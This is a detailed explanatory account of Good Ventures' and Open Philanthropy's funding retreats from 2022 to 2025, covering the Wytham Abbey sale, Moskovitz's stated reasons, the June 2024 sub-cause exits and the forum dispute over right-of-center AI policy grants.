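Wytham Abbey, whose purchase Berger came to regret, is a manor house dating from about 1480. Effective Ventures bought it for just under £15 million to hold conferences and retreats. According to its grant record, Open Philanthropy made two grants totalling £17.3 million, or about $23 million, for the abbey's purchase, renovation and running costs. It was modelled on a type of retreat centre that older foundations, such as Rockefeller, had also funded. If the abbey proved less cost-effective than the alternatives, Effective Ventures would sell it and use the proceeds for its own running costs.

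The New Yorker mentioned the purchase of Wytham Abbey in August 2022, but it drew little reaction until early December, weeks after FTX went bankrupt, when Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism, tweeted about it. *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey?* describes feeling shocked, angry and upset on seeing the tweet, and concedes that Torres had a point despite disliking much of Torres's other work. People outside the movement called the place a castle, which made it easy to mock people who told others to weigh every donation by how much good it did.

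In spring 2024, Effective Ventures said in *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* that, after hearing from its major donors, it would close the project and sell the house. Habryka objected in the comments that the decision seemed driven by public relations. He argued that an empty house would cost money for years or sell at a large discount, so it was probably worth keeping open in the meantime. He also thought that giving up a project to protect appearances would invite any large enough online mob to attack other projects. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had told him that they now gave appearances substantially more weight in their grants.

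Max Daniel, who had led Open Philanthropy's evaluation, replied that the recommendation rested mainly on cost-effectiveness. The abbey could save money on events that would have taken place anyway, make some new events possible, and perhaps improve conversations through its setting. The evaluation compared these benefits with the running costs, excluding the money tied up in the building. The abbey would have comfortably met the standard in force before November 2022, but it clearly failed the higher standard that followed FTX's collapse.

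Another commenter's rough estimate may explain why. Owning a property might cost 5% of its value a year, or about £750,000 for the abbey. If it hosted 20 retreats a year, each would have to save £37,500 to cover that. The commenter guessed that housing 25 people in Oxford for four nights might cost only about $20,000. The commenter had no access to the accounts, and the estimate excludes any benefit from events that would not otherwise have happened.

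Daniel's evaluation still took publicity into account, because some organisations might avoid the venue over its associations, which would make it less useful in future. Daniel ranked such concerns among the ten most important considerations but outside the top three, behind practical matters such as the number of bathrooms. If the other figures had looked better, Daniel would have spent more time on the wider publicity problem and might still have recommended against funding.

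Daniel also expected Open Philanthropy's leaders, and possibly Tuna and Moskovitz, to examine a favourable recommendation more closely than usual, which probably affected how hard Daniel looked for ways to rescue the project. Daniel's account is a rare first-hand description of how a donor's expected reaction can influence a grant before anyone asks the donor. It does not show that the expectation decided the case, since the abbey had already failed the ordinary test.

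Berger regretted the original purchase. As joint chief executive he could have objected, but he had judged that the grant posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy as an institution and that it was not his place to stop it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had sought the money for the abbey, thought it reasonable to regret giving publicity too little weight in a marginal grant. But he thought appearances should influence decisions without driving them, and that it would be unwise to reject a clearly good grant because of them.

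Effective Ventures completed the sale on 11 November 2025. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* reported the price, £5.95 million, from the charity's accounts. *Guy Raveh's Quick takes* put the loss on the purchase price at about £9 million, which a commenter there attributed to the charity's hurry to be rid of an embarrassment. But the sale took about a year and a half. Effective Ventures said it had lowered its guide price on the advice of two property firms because the market for country estates was weak, and it chose not to wait for a possible recovery.

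### Moskovitz on trusting a community

In February 2024, after more than a year of such stories, Moskovitz published *Works in Progress*, an essay explaining his approach to giving and why he was wary of confident moral reasoning. He wrote that utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most overall wellbeing, often guided his philanthropy but was too uncertain to settle many questions. In daily life he relied on character and on duties that hold even when breaking them seems likely to do more good. For example, he obeyed the law without calculating each time whether a crime would have better results. The essay discusses Bankman-Fried under a heading about overconfident effective altruists.

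The essay also gives donors a reason to limit their reliance on the movement's judgment. Moskovitz later summarised this part in a reply to Gooen, writing that effective altruists agree on the question of how to do the most good but not on the answer, and that many of them are "alien to me and my values". If so, a donor learns little about whether to trust a person's projects from that person's membership of the movement.

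One reader praised the essay but thought it blamed individuals for FTX and overlooked the community's failure to detect the problem. Moskovitz replied that he would favour auditing any major donor whose wealth was more mysterious than his own. But he doubted that the next scandal would look like FTX, and predicted that the movement would miss it too. He had written the essay partly so that people would not treat such a failure as fatal to effective altruism or any other movement.

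He expected others to hold him responsible for things he could not prevent. In his reply to Gooen, he said that he could withhold money after something went wrong, which would badly damage his reputation in the community, but could not have stopped Bankman-Fried from appearing on podcasts. In June 2024 he gave an example from San Francisco, where many people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he had not even voted for. The only link was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that backed Boudin in later years. A public clarification had helped only a little.

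A donor who thinks this way may rather avoid a doubtful grant than explain it afterwards, and may want to see more grants before they go out. In March 2024 Berger reported that Tuna and Moskovitz had become more involved, and that some decisions Open Philanthropy's staff would until recently have made alone would now reflect the two donors' views. Tuna had driven much of this change, so the essay cannot fully explain it.

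### Manifest and the date of the cuts

The Guardian published a story on Manifest on 16 June 2024, under a headline that said Bankman-Fried had funded a group with racist ties. Manifest is a conference about forecasting and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. It was held at Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that Lightcone runs as a conference venue. In the extract that the Center for Genetics and Society republished, the Guardian reported that events at Lighthaven had given a platform to prominent people "linked to scientific racism". It also reported that FTX's administrators wanted back almost $5 million that they alleged had helped to buy the property.

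Court filings supported the report that the administrators had made the demand, but did not yet support the allegation behind it. Lightcone disputed the connection between FTX's money and the hotel, and each side had a legal interest in its own version. Defenders of the conference found factual errors in the article, at least one of which the Guardian corrected. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that arguing about these errors let people avoid the unrefuted claim that some attendees and speakers had ties to racist or eugenicist groups.

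The article almost certainly came too late to affect Good Ventures' choice of which areas to leave. It appeared within days of the announcement that Good Ventures would withdraw from some areas, but Open Philanthropy had notified the affected grantees before the announcement, and Good Ventures must have chosen the areas earlier still. The dispute over whom to invite, however, was older than the article, and Moskovitz did complain that month about the rationalist community's willingness to make room for fringe opinions.

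### Press targets and later cuts

In the June 2024 discussion of Good Ventures' withdrawal from some funding areas, a commenter argued that nearly all the past year's hostile coverage had concerned work Good Ventures would keep funding. According to the commenter, the areas it was leaving had attracted little bad press, with Wytham Abbey as a possible exception. The table lists the main stories for comparison with this claim.

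| Story | Target | What Good Ventures did |
|---|---|---|
| Wytham Abbey, from December 2022 | Lavish spending on a venue | Stopped funding it, before the June 2024 withdrawal |
| TIME, March 2023 | Movement leaders who had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried | Kept funding the movement, to a higher standard |
| Politico, from October 2023 | AI policy fellows and think tanks | Kept most of this work, but limited policy work run by or aimed at conservatives |
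| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | Directors with ties to the movement | Had no current grant to cut, and kept funding AI safety |
| The Guardian, June 2024 | Lightcone's venue and Manifest's speakers | Stopped funding Lightcone, before the story appeared |

The commenter was mostly right. Politico's reporting was the most direct attack on Good Ventures' AI spending, which largely continued. Research on digital minds and insect welfare lost support even though it had drawn almost no hostile headlines. Lightcone is a second exception, after Wytham Abbey, but the Guardian's story cannot explain the decision about Lightcone because the decision came first. A longer list of articles might change this conclusion, and some of the coverage criticized things a funder could not cut, such as the conduct of OpenAI's directors.

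The pattern is consistent with a donor who weighed likely trouble against how much he believed in the work, but it rules out one who simply dropped whatever newspapers attacked. The first kind of donor would keep funding AI policy despite the bad press because he thought it important, and might drop an obscure subject before any reporter noticed it. Moskovitz described something close to this when he said the cuts fell where conviction was low and the potential for pain was greatest, though he added that reputation was too narrow a description of the pain.

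Moskovitz agreed with the commenter that plenty of negative attention would continue, and said he came from the "less is less" school of PR. On this view, a cut is worthwhile even if some criticism continues, because the donor has one fewer area to defend. Habryka replied that the cuts would reduce favourable attention too. He believed that unusual research had helped attract Tallinn and other large donors, and that fewer such people would take an interest without it. Moskovitz doubted that those donors had come because of Open Philanthropy's grants, and thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition.

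## June 2024: what Good Ventures stopped funding

On 14 June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not expand into new causes in the near term. A sub-cause is a line of work within a larger programme, such as insect welfare within farm animal welfare. Together, the areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area, and no whole programme would close. Good Ventures generally expected to keep increasing its grants in its existing focus areas, through Open Philanthropy.

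Good Ventures said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. It cited its leaders' limited time and energy, told the affected grantees that the decision did not reflect the value of their work, and accepted that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good. Previously, Good Ventures had accepted almost everything Open Philanthropy recommended, so an organisation that lost funding had usually failed to persuade Open Philanthropy's staff. Now an organisation could lose funding even if the staff still thought highly of it.

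### What 5% meant in dollars

Good Ventures did not put a dollar figure on the exits, but its 2023 giving allows a rough upper limit. It gave about $579 million that year, nearly all on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, and 5% of that is about $29 million. Berger put Open Philanthropy's annual giving at more than $750 million, which would raise the limit to about $37.5 million. The smaller base fits the announcement better because Good Ventures was describing its own grantmaking. The same percentage would be a larger sum today, since Coefficient Giving's *Annual Reviews* reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, though that includes other donors' money.

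The 10% limit applied to each focus area separately. If AI safety spending was still near McAleese's 2022 estimate of $73 million, the exits could have cut it by up to about $7 million a year. Good Ventures treats "global catastrophic risks capacity building", which includes training and support for people entering the field, as a separate focus area. Cuts affecting AI safety groups could therefore fall under two budgets, each with its own limit.

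These percentages understate the effect on grantees, because Good Ventures was much larger than the fields it was leaving. Wild Animal Initiative, a research group with a budget of about $4.4 million in 2023, got about half its money through Open Philanthropy, according to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*. That half was less than 0.4% of Good Ventures' giving that year.

A small field may also struggle to replace the money because all its groups lose the same donor at once and then approach the same few other donors. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared this to a mass layoff. Americans expect more notice of a mass layoff than of a single dismissal, because many people with similar skills will soon be looking for work in the same place.

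Neither percentage measured the effect of Good Ventures' decision not to expand into new causes. The 5% was a share of its grantmaking, so it left out any money that causes it had never funded might otherwise have received.

### Which areas lost support

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the areas Good Ventures had stopped funding. Tremlett (2024) noted this in November 2024 in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, which asked grantees to describe what had happened to them. Some donors wanted a list so that they could fill the gaps. But Moskovitz complained that people wanted to "debate the borders" of the exits, and he preferred to disclose less to give them less to argue about.

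The table reconstructs the list from later statements. An area is *confirmed* if Good Ventures, Moskovitz or Open Philanthropy acknowledged the restriction, *reported* if a grantee described it, and *inferred* if outsiders pieced it together.

| Area | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds research | Confirmed, June 2024 | Berger named it as a new area that Good Ventures did not plan to fund |
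| Wild animals and invertebrates | Reported by several grantees; confirmed for wild animals | Grantees' accounts and an "exit grant" in the funder's records |
| Rationalist community work | Reported by a grantee; confirmed in outline | Habryka's account of Lightcone and Moskovitz's replies |
| Some macrostrategy | Inferred in 2024; confirmed, October 2025 | Open Philanthropy's later statement that Good Ventures had become more open to it |
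| Some right-of-center AI policy work | Confirmed, November 2024 | A statement by the leader of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team |
| Community building for high-school students | Reported by a grantee; link to the June decision uncertain | An account from Leaf, which works with that age group |
| Gene editing | Inferred | A forum commenter's list |

Longterm Wiki's *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* copies a record in which Open Philanthropy describes a $200,000 gift to New York University in July 2024 as an "exit grant". This is the clearest evidence from the funder's side that Good Ventures stopped funding work on wild animals.

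Digital minds research is the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Good Ventures refused to enter this area rather than leaving it. Berger, who relayed the announcement for Open Philanthropy, cited it as an example of a subject staff had wanted to explore. Even so, Kieran Greig of Rethink Priorities told Tremlett that the change had probably lost his organisation significant funding for work on digital sentience, though he called this estimate speculative.

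Good Ventures also withdrew from rationalist community work. Habryka reported that Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend grants to Lightcone, even though Lightcone worked on AI safety. Based on an email he had received and what others told him, he thought Good Ventures was ruling out particular methods, associations and conclusions as well as subjects, even among people who shared its aim of making AI safe.

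If a funder stops funding only work on AI sentience, a group that mostly forecasts AI progress but does a little work on sentience can still get a grant for its forecasting. If the funder avoids any group associated with AI sentience, the group loses funding for both. Habryka believed that Good Ventures was avoiding whole groups, and he expected that AI Impacts, a research group whose work he valued, might lose support as a result.

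Moskovitz at first described the policy as reducing the number of areas he had to answer for. When Habryka pressed him, he conceded that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" because he could not know every grantee. Habryka accepted this as fair and withdrew any suggestion of lying, but he still thought the announcement should have been clearer. The exchange supports Habryka's claim that the exits did not neatly follow subject areas, but it does not establish exactly which groups the policy excluded.

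Moskovitz has deleted his forum account, so his comments in this discussion now appear as anonymous, alongside some by other people, according to podcast notes on Longterm Wiki. This makes it harder to tell who wrote what, though a stored copy of his profile shows some of his comments under his name.

Some of Lightcone's losses came before June 2024. It had applied for funding about 14 months earlier, and after a long delay Open Philanthropy told Habryka it was not interested in supporting any of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong. So Good Ventures' new policy cannot explain every rejection that rationalist groups remember from this period.

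Macrostrategy is research on the large questions that shape humanity's long-term prospects, such as whether a civilisation could spread through space and what it should do first. In 2024 Habryka listed it among the kinds of work he feared would decline. Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy clearly indicated a restriction until October 2025, when Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of proposals in macrostrategy and futurism. The announcement implies that Good Ventures had previously turned away some such proposals, but not that it had rejected the whole field.

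Jamie Harris, who runs Leaf, told Tremlett that Open Philanthropy had stopped making community-building grants aimed at high-school students or other minors. He attributed the policy to Open Philanthropy rather than to Good Ventures, so it may have been a separate decision that took effect around the same time.

Habryka's own list of people and groups who could no longer get Open Philanthropy's support was much longer, and included most of the people he credited with creating the field of AI safety. He warned that he was speculating and that some details were likely to be wrong. At least one entry was misleading. He listed the Alignment Research Center, a technical research group, because Open Philanthropy was not funding it at the time. But he noted that the group had been avoiding the money because of a conflict of interest, and an Open Philanthropy programme leader later wrote that Open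 Philanthropy had funded the group before and would be willing to do so again.

### The higher bar for everything else

Berger also announced that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for recommending any grant that could draw on Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth", meaning the time and energy Moskovitz and Tuna had for understanding a grant, answering questions about it and dealing with any trouble it caused. Open Philanthropy's programme staff would face more constraints as a result.

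Suppose an officer has two $500,000 proposals and expects them to do equal good. One would fund an established university group's ongoing research, and the other a new group whose founder often gets into public arguments. Before June 2024, the officer might have recommended both. Under the new bar, the officer could recommend the second only if it seemed likely to do more good than the first, to make up for the attention it might demand, though Berger did not say how much more.

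This rule could affect far more grants than the exits did, because the exits covered less than a tenth of any focus area and the rule applied to everything that remained. It also had no published boundary, so officers had to predict which proposals would trouble the donors. Wrongly approving a grant was riskier for an officer than wrongly rejecting one, because Moskovitz and Tuna would hear about a grant that caused an unexpected dispute but would probably never hear about a good proposal dropped out of excessive caution.

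The bar also did not appear in public records. Habryka suspected that it would distort the staff's judgment as well as their choices, because repeated disagreements with the main donor are uncomfortable. He expected Open Philanthropy's estimates of a grant's value to become less accurate on subjects where Good Ventures had strong opinions, but offered no evidence that any particular estimate had changed.

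Applicants could respond to the bar with a *chilling effect*, avoiding anything that might count against them, including activities no funder had ruled out. After Habryka described how people around him had reacted, Moskovitz accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He had not intended it and said he would try to reduce it. His admission is some evidence of the effect because it went against his interest, but he was relying on Habryka's account, not his own observation.

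The participants disagreed about how much the bar would matter. Berger expected "somewhat more constraints" and pointed out that individual officers had never had the final say over their grants. Habryka predicted that Open Philanthropy's staff, if surveyed, would say they could no longer make a substantial share of their most valuable grants. Moskovitz replied that the problem was inseparable from the lack of other donors. If Open Philanthropy had another large donor to approach, a grant that demanded too much of Good Ventures' attention could still go ahead.

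By November 2024 there was some evidence that this was happening. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, wrote under his forum name, lukeprog (2024), in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks. In the previous year it had helped to move tens of millions of dollars of their money, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding.

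But these donors were not a full substitute for Good Ventures. According to Muehlhauser, they turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, and Good Ventures was among the most open and flexible of the AI funders that Open Philanthropy advised. Another donor could now fund a proposal that was unsuitable for Good Ventures, but only if the proposal fit that donor's own restrictions.

### The dispute over right-of-center AI policy work

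Right-of-center AI policy work means US AI policy work run by conservatives or aimed at them. People disagree about what it includes, but a conservative think tank's draft of an AI law clearly counts. A bipartisan institute's briefings for senators from both parties are a less clear case, because they are aimed partly at conservatives but may not be run by them. One participant in the dispute suggested asking what share of a supposedly bipartisan group's staff were Republicans. This is a rough test, since a mostly Democratic staff can still work seriously with Republicans.

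Habryka made the broadest claim, writing that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to support anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He attributed this to Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party, and worried that withholding this support would polarise the whole field. An AI policy group that could lose all its funding by working with conservatives would avoid them, and safety proposals would then reach Congress mainly through one party.

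Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction-market company Manifold, reposted the claim in the discussion Tremlett had started. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied the next day, "This is false." Habryka objected that Robinson had given no evidence, then proposed a milder statement he thought Robinson might accept, that Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant about right-leaning groups but would still fund some that looked good enough.

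Habryka had already limited his claim in another comment. He agreed that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan work, including the Horizon Institute's fellowships. But he suspected that the programme's funding might be in danger if a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited it, but not if the fellow became a prominent Democrat. This had not happened, so nobody could check his prediction.

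Others looked for counterexamples to the original claim. Max Nadeau cited Civita, a Norwegian think tank that Open Philanthropy had supported to discuss foreign aid with conservative legislators. Habryka replied that he had meant American politics, and that a Norwegian party on the right might hold very different views from an American one. The Civita grant disproves the claim as he first worded it, but it is weak evidence of whether Good Ventures would support a Republican AI group in Washington.

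Another commenter offered two American examples. The first was the Niskanen Center, a think tank that grew out of the libertarian movement, which had received three Open Philanthropy grants for immigration policy work. The commenter didn't date the grants and considered the think tank centrist rather than clearly right-leaning. The stronger example was the Nolan Center for Justice, part of the American Conservative Union, which organises the conservative conference CPAC. Open Philanthropy supported the Nolan Center in 2021 through its criminal justice reform work.

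The Nolan grant shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund a plainly conservative organisation's work on a shared goal. But Open Philanthropy made the grant about three years before Good Ventures announced its exits, and it had nothing to do with AI. Open Philanthropy also turned its criminal justice programme into an independent organisation in late 2021, as Berger mentioned in his review of 2023. The programme most clearly open to such grants had therefore left well before the dispute began.

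### A check of the 2024 grants with a chatbot

Habryka also tried to check the claim against the public record. He gave OpenAI's o1-preview a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's grants since January 2024 and asked whether any had gone to a right-of-center US political think tank or organisation. The model found no such grants.

Jeff Kaufman, another forum user, suspected that most of the grants were not political. He suggested asking the same question about left-of-center organisations, since low numbers on both sides would be weak evidence of bias. Habryka did so, and the model picked out 11 of the 151 grants. They totalled about $6.4 million, or 4% of the roughly $162 million in the spreadsheet.

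The classification behind the count of 11 to 0 was poor. Two of the 11 grants went to groups that campaign for more housing, a cause that Kaufman thought belonged to neither side. Others paid for work on foreign aid, plant-based food and farm animals. Kaufman agreed that people who work on these subjects often lean left, but did not think this made the work itself left-wing. The model also counted aid campaigns in Japan and Korea, although its own proposed criteria excluded work that was not primarily American policy advocacy.

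Habryka had also worded the two questions differently. In the first, he asked about right-of-center *organisations*, and in the second, about left-of-center *policy work*, which could include a single project at a neutral organisation. The second question was therefore easier to satisfy.

None of the 11 grants concerned AI, so even if the model had sorted them all correctly, the result would have described Open Philanthropy's work on housing, health and animals rather than the AI policy grants that started the argument. Habryka saw that the answer was weak and suggested that someone look more closely at the AI grants.

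The spreadsheet was also incomplete. Good Ventures had given $575 million on Open Philanthropy's advice in 2023, so a total of $162 million by November 2024 suggests that many of the year's grants were not yet public. Berger later explained that the database generally leaves out grants that Open Philanthropy recommends to other donors. If Open Philanthropy was sending conservative groups to those donors, as it said, their grants would not have appeared. Habryka acknowledged that, so soon after the policy change, he would not expect many counterexamples even if he was wrong.

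### Whether money or good proposals were scarce

Muehlhauser's post of 14 November addressed what he called misconceptions about Open Philanthropy. He wrote that most people in AI policy were personally left-of-center, so work that engaged conservatives was especially urgent and neglected. His team regularly recommended right-of-center opportunities to "several funders". A reader called Jason noticed that Muehlhauser had not mentioned Good Ventures and asked whether it was closed to such work.

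Muehlhauser replied on 19 November that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy, might change, and were far from excluding everything even slightly right of center. He added that Good Ventures still funded plenty of work that engaged Republicans, including the Horizon fellowships.

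This concession of a restriction is the best evidence on the main question because it came from the person whose team recommended the grants, while he was defending his organisation. Habryka was therefore right that a policy existed, but wrong about its extent. He thought most readers of the first post would have concluded that Good Ventures had no substantial objection to right-of-center grants, and that only further questions had corrected this impression.

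Muehlhauser did not think the restriction should change many people's plans. His team had searched for right-of-center opportunities for years and found only a few that seemed likely enough to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such work. If he was right, a strong conservative group could get money without Good Ventures, and the field mainly needed more people to start such groups.

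Habryka disagreed. The other donors rejected most recommendations, so he thought Good Ventures' reluctance still meant much less money for this work and discouraged founders from attempting it. He also argued that Muehlhauser's team did not know most of the people who could do it well, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. He knew of one or two projects that had found funding with some involvement from Open Philanthropy, and believed this involvement had been slightly unhelpful. Muehlhauser guessed that in those cases his colleagues had not thought the proposals were very good, and asked Habryka to send promising people to Open Philanthropy's open call.

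They also disagreed about how much money the other donors provided. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures accounted for at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team. Berger later reported that other funders had provided about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, which means about 85% came from Good Ventures.

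Habryka, however, wanted to count only money that would not have gone to the same kind of work without Open Philanthropy. For example, other donors were giving about $20 million a year to a pooled fund against lead poisoning, and he credited Open Philanthropy with half of that. That $10 million is under 2% of the roughly $600 million a year that Good Ventures gave on Open Philanthropy's advice, so Open Philanthropy would have needed about three such funds to pass 5%. The 50% credit was a guess, and Habryka admitted that the share from other donors might be substantially higher in AI policy, the area relevant here.

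The shortage of proposals and the largest donor's reluctance could also reinforce each other. A founder who believes that Good Ventures will refuse may never write a proposal, which leaves Open Philanthropy's staff with fewer to recommend. This cannot fully explain the shortage, since the team had been searching for years and the field already had few conservatives. But Muehlhauser did not say when Good Ventures first expressed its reluctance, so it is impossible to tell how much of the shortage came before it.

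Jason argued that people needed to know about such a restriction even if the donor had every right to impose it. Someone who cared about conservative AI policy might decide to earn money and fund the work instead of seeking a job in the field. Another reader, David Mathers, asked Muehlhauser which kinds of advocacy Good Ventures had ruled out. Muehlhauser did not answer in that discussion, so anyone planning a conservative AI policy group still had to guess whether Good Ventures would consider funding it.

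## The argument over Good Ventures' reasons

Good Ventures had attributed its exits to its leaders' limited time and energy. Many readers suspected that Moskovitz and Tuna were protecting their reputations. Moskovitz answered them in the comments in June 2024, mostly while arguing with Habryka. He cited reputation and limited attention, but also his fear of political retribution and work that had never convinced him.

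These reasons call for different remedies. If a donor is short of attention, co-funders can take on some of his responsibilities. If he does not believe in the work, somebody may persuade him, or a donor who does believe in it may take over. If he fears a scandal, persuading him that the work is good will achieve less, because a scandal would hurt him anyway.

Moskovitz's name no longer appears on the June 2024 comments, but a stored copy of his profile confirms that he wrote the remarks on retribution, conviction, the chilling effect and people he loathed. Other participants quoted two more important comments as his, one apparently agreeing that reputation was the reason and the other complaining about the term "PR risk".

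### The agreement that Moskovitz took back

The apparent agreement began with Habryka's guess that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about work that could damage their public reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might cause them more problems. Moskovitz replied that this was "basically right", though he thought the problems affected the effective altruism brand as well as the couple. Research on digital minds, for example, could lead people to think that AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. He considered this only one of many ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

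Many readers took the comment as an admission that the exits were about public relations. Moskovitz then withdrew it, writing that everyone had misunderstood what he thought he was affirming. He explained that Habryka's sentence had two parts joined by "or", and that he had been pleased that the second part went beyond reputation. He asked people to quote his comments instead of paraphrasing them.

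Moskovitz's explanation is only partly convincing. The second half of Habryka's sentence could cover burdens such as stress and lost time. But Moskovitz also said that his own example was not about reputation, and the *Terminator* comparison concerns how outsiders see AI safety. He was right if "reputation" means only his own good name, because the public could misunderstand the field without having heard of him, but not if it includes the standing of people linked to him.

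Moskovitz called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" for the decision. He listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as other constraints on grantmaking, and considered them more limiting than money. But he also included reputation among his reasons, writing in another comment that he could not divorce himself from responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise". Nothing he wrote shows that the other reasons were a cover for concern about reputation.

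The participants also disagreed about whether the abandoned subjects were likely to cause embarrassment. Habryka would have been very surprised if digital minds research had done so, because he expected intelligent people to see why somebody might study the question. Another commenter said that highly educated friends had thought it strange to spend money on the welfare of future machines. This commenter could easily imagine a hostile article about rich people in Silicon Valley who put robot minds ahead of millions of suffering people. Neither had strong evidence, since the commenter was drawing on a few conversations and Habryka on his own intuition.

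### Attention and conviction

One commenter could not see why digital minds research should take more of the donors' attention than technical AI safety, a much larger field. Habryka guessed that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that the donors did not value the work and that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. Good Ventures had partly conceded this in its announcement, where it said it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt more "bought in" to, as well as ones they had time for.

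Moskovitz said that he spent some energy on nearly every cause area, and that this was harder when he lacked conviction. His example was insect welfare, which he had compared with helping chickens, cows or pigs. He had thought about it for a long time and might still have been open to persuasion, but nobody had persuaded him yet. He said the sums were small but growing, and that farm animal welfare contained more and more minor areas like this one. He had deferred to others "for a really long time, until it became too much".

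This answers the commenter's question fairly well. Defending work one believes in is less draining than defending work one has accepted on somebody else's advice, so technical AI safety could take far more of Moskovitz's time and still be worth it to him. He wrote that he felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety", and wanted digital minds research to find a funder who would also take on the intellectual and communications work. He said he did include digital minds within his moral concern.

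The attention explanation is hard to test because outsiders cannot measure how tired a donor is. It has some independent support, since Berger had reported in March 2024 that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved in grant decisions, which takes time. But the couple had chosen to become more involved, so their shortage of attention came partly from no longer wanting to delegate.

### Not wanting to pay for the platform

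Concern for reputation and tiredness don't explain all of Moskovitz's comments. He wrote that he cared about where his responsibility lay and no longer wanted to wake up to "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed only to discover I paid for the platform". He added, "That fact matters to me."

If a grant could be made in perfect secrecy, a donor worried only about his reputation would have no reason to refuse, but a donor who objected to paying for the platform would still refuse because the money would still be his. Moskovitz's remark describes the second donor. It also fits his essay *Works in Progress*, in which he wrote that duties shape how he pursues good results.

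Another commenter had suggested that Moskovitz wanted to fund only what he could endorse, because he thought people should take responsibility for the consequences of their actions. Moskovitz replied that this described some of his thinking but not all of it. In a comment to Habryka about the rationalist community, he wrote that he no longer wanted to be responsible for it "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probability).

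He objected to how the rationalists treated *decoupling*, the habit of judging an idea separately from its associations and from the other opinions of the person who holds it. He thought the community had turned this into a purity test and welcomed people with fringe opinions as long as they held at least one unpopular but true view. He could not control the norms of effective altruism, he wrote, "but I can control whether I fuel it".

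Habryka thought this was a poor description. He wrote that rationalists did not dismiss what a person said on one subject because of their shunned opinions on another, but were very selective about whom they respected in the long run. He had found many people on LessWrong despicable, and thought a forum's operator should let readers judge such people for themselves. Another commenter thought the rationalist forum was no edgier than the effective altruist one, and that the Manifest conference was hardly more rationalist than effective altruist.

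A commenter on a later forum post, who admitted to knowing little of the background, argued that Habryka's frequent contrast between caring about reputation and caring about truth missed the point if Moskovitz's objection was moral. The commenter believed that Moskovitz did not want to support racism, directly or indirectly, and that people often mention reputation only to avoid an endless argument about what counts as racist. Moskovitz did not put it in these terms in the discussion, but his "loathe" comment makes a moral objection at least as plausible as a reputational one for this part of the exits.

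### Fear of retribution

Of the reasons, fear of political retribution explains the least. In June 2024, a few months before a presidential election, Moskovitz wrote of his "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work". He called this work "a stressful side hustle" and said he had hoped it would not recur.

However, he offered it as an example of a burden he was willing to bear because he had conviction. He did not connect it with any area that Good Ventures was leaving, and he noted that the political work was arguably not part of effective altruism. The fear may have left him with less energy for subjects he cared about less, such as insects, but nothing in his comments suggests that he dropped digital minds or wild animals because a politician might punish him for them. The fear also does not easily explain the limits on right-of-center AI policy work, since a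 donor worried about Republicans might have found some conservative grantees useful.

### Why a grant might have to be obviously safe

In April 2025, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton interviewed Habryka for a podcast episode called *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He argued that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024, and that this had tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a project had to be good and its risk to the donor's reputation had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

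Suppose a programme officer has spent three weeks studying a research group with an odd name and an outspoken founder. The officer has read the founder's old posts, spoken to former colleagues and concluded that a scandal is very unlikely. Moskovitz, who has done none of this, would see the name and the founder, and might remember a similar group that caused trouble. The officer could explain the difference in an hour, but if Moskovitz can't spare the hour, the officer's best choice may be to drop the proposal, even though the two would have agreed if they had talked.

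The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided" and said that nobody involved, including Habryka, was happy about this. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. Habryka had a stake in the argument, because his organisation had lost Open Philanthropy's support.

Open Philanthropy's leaders had conceded part of Habryka's case in June 2024. Habryka predicted that staff would lose a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants. Someone who appears to be Berger agreed with that description, but called "huge" a matter of judgment. Berger also stressed that Open Philanthropy would still work on the abandoned areas if another funder wanted a partner.

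An anonymous commenter had heard differently, and was fairly confident that staff had been told they were no longer working on certain subjects, with no suggestion that they look for other funding. Based on conversations with people who dealt with Open Philanthropy's leaders, the commenter suspected that some of those leaders also wanted to drop these subjects. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, better communication with Moskovitz would not have saved every grant.

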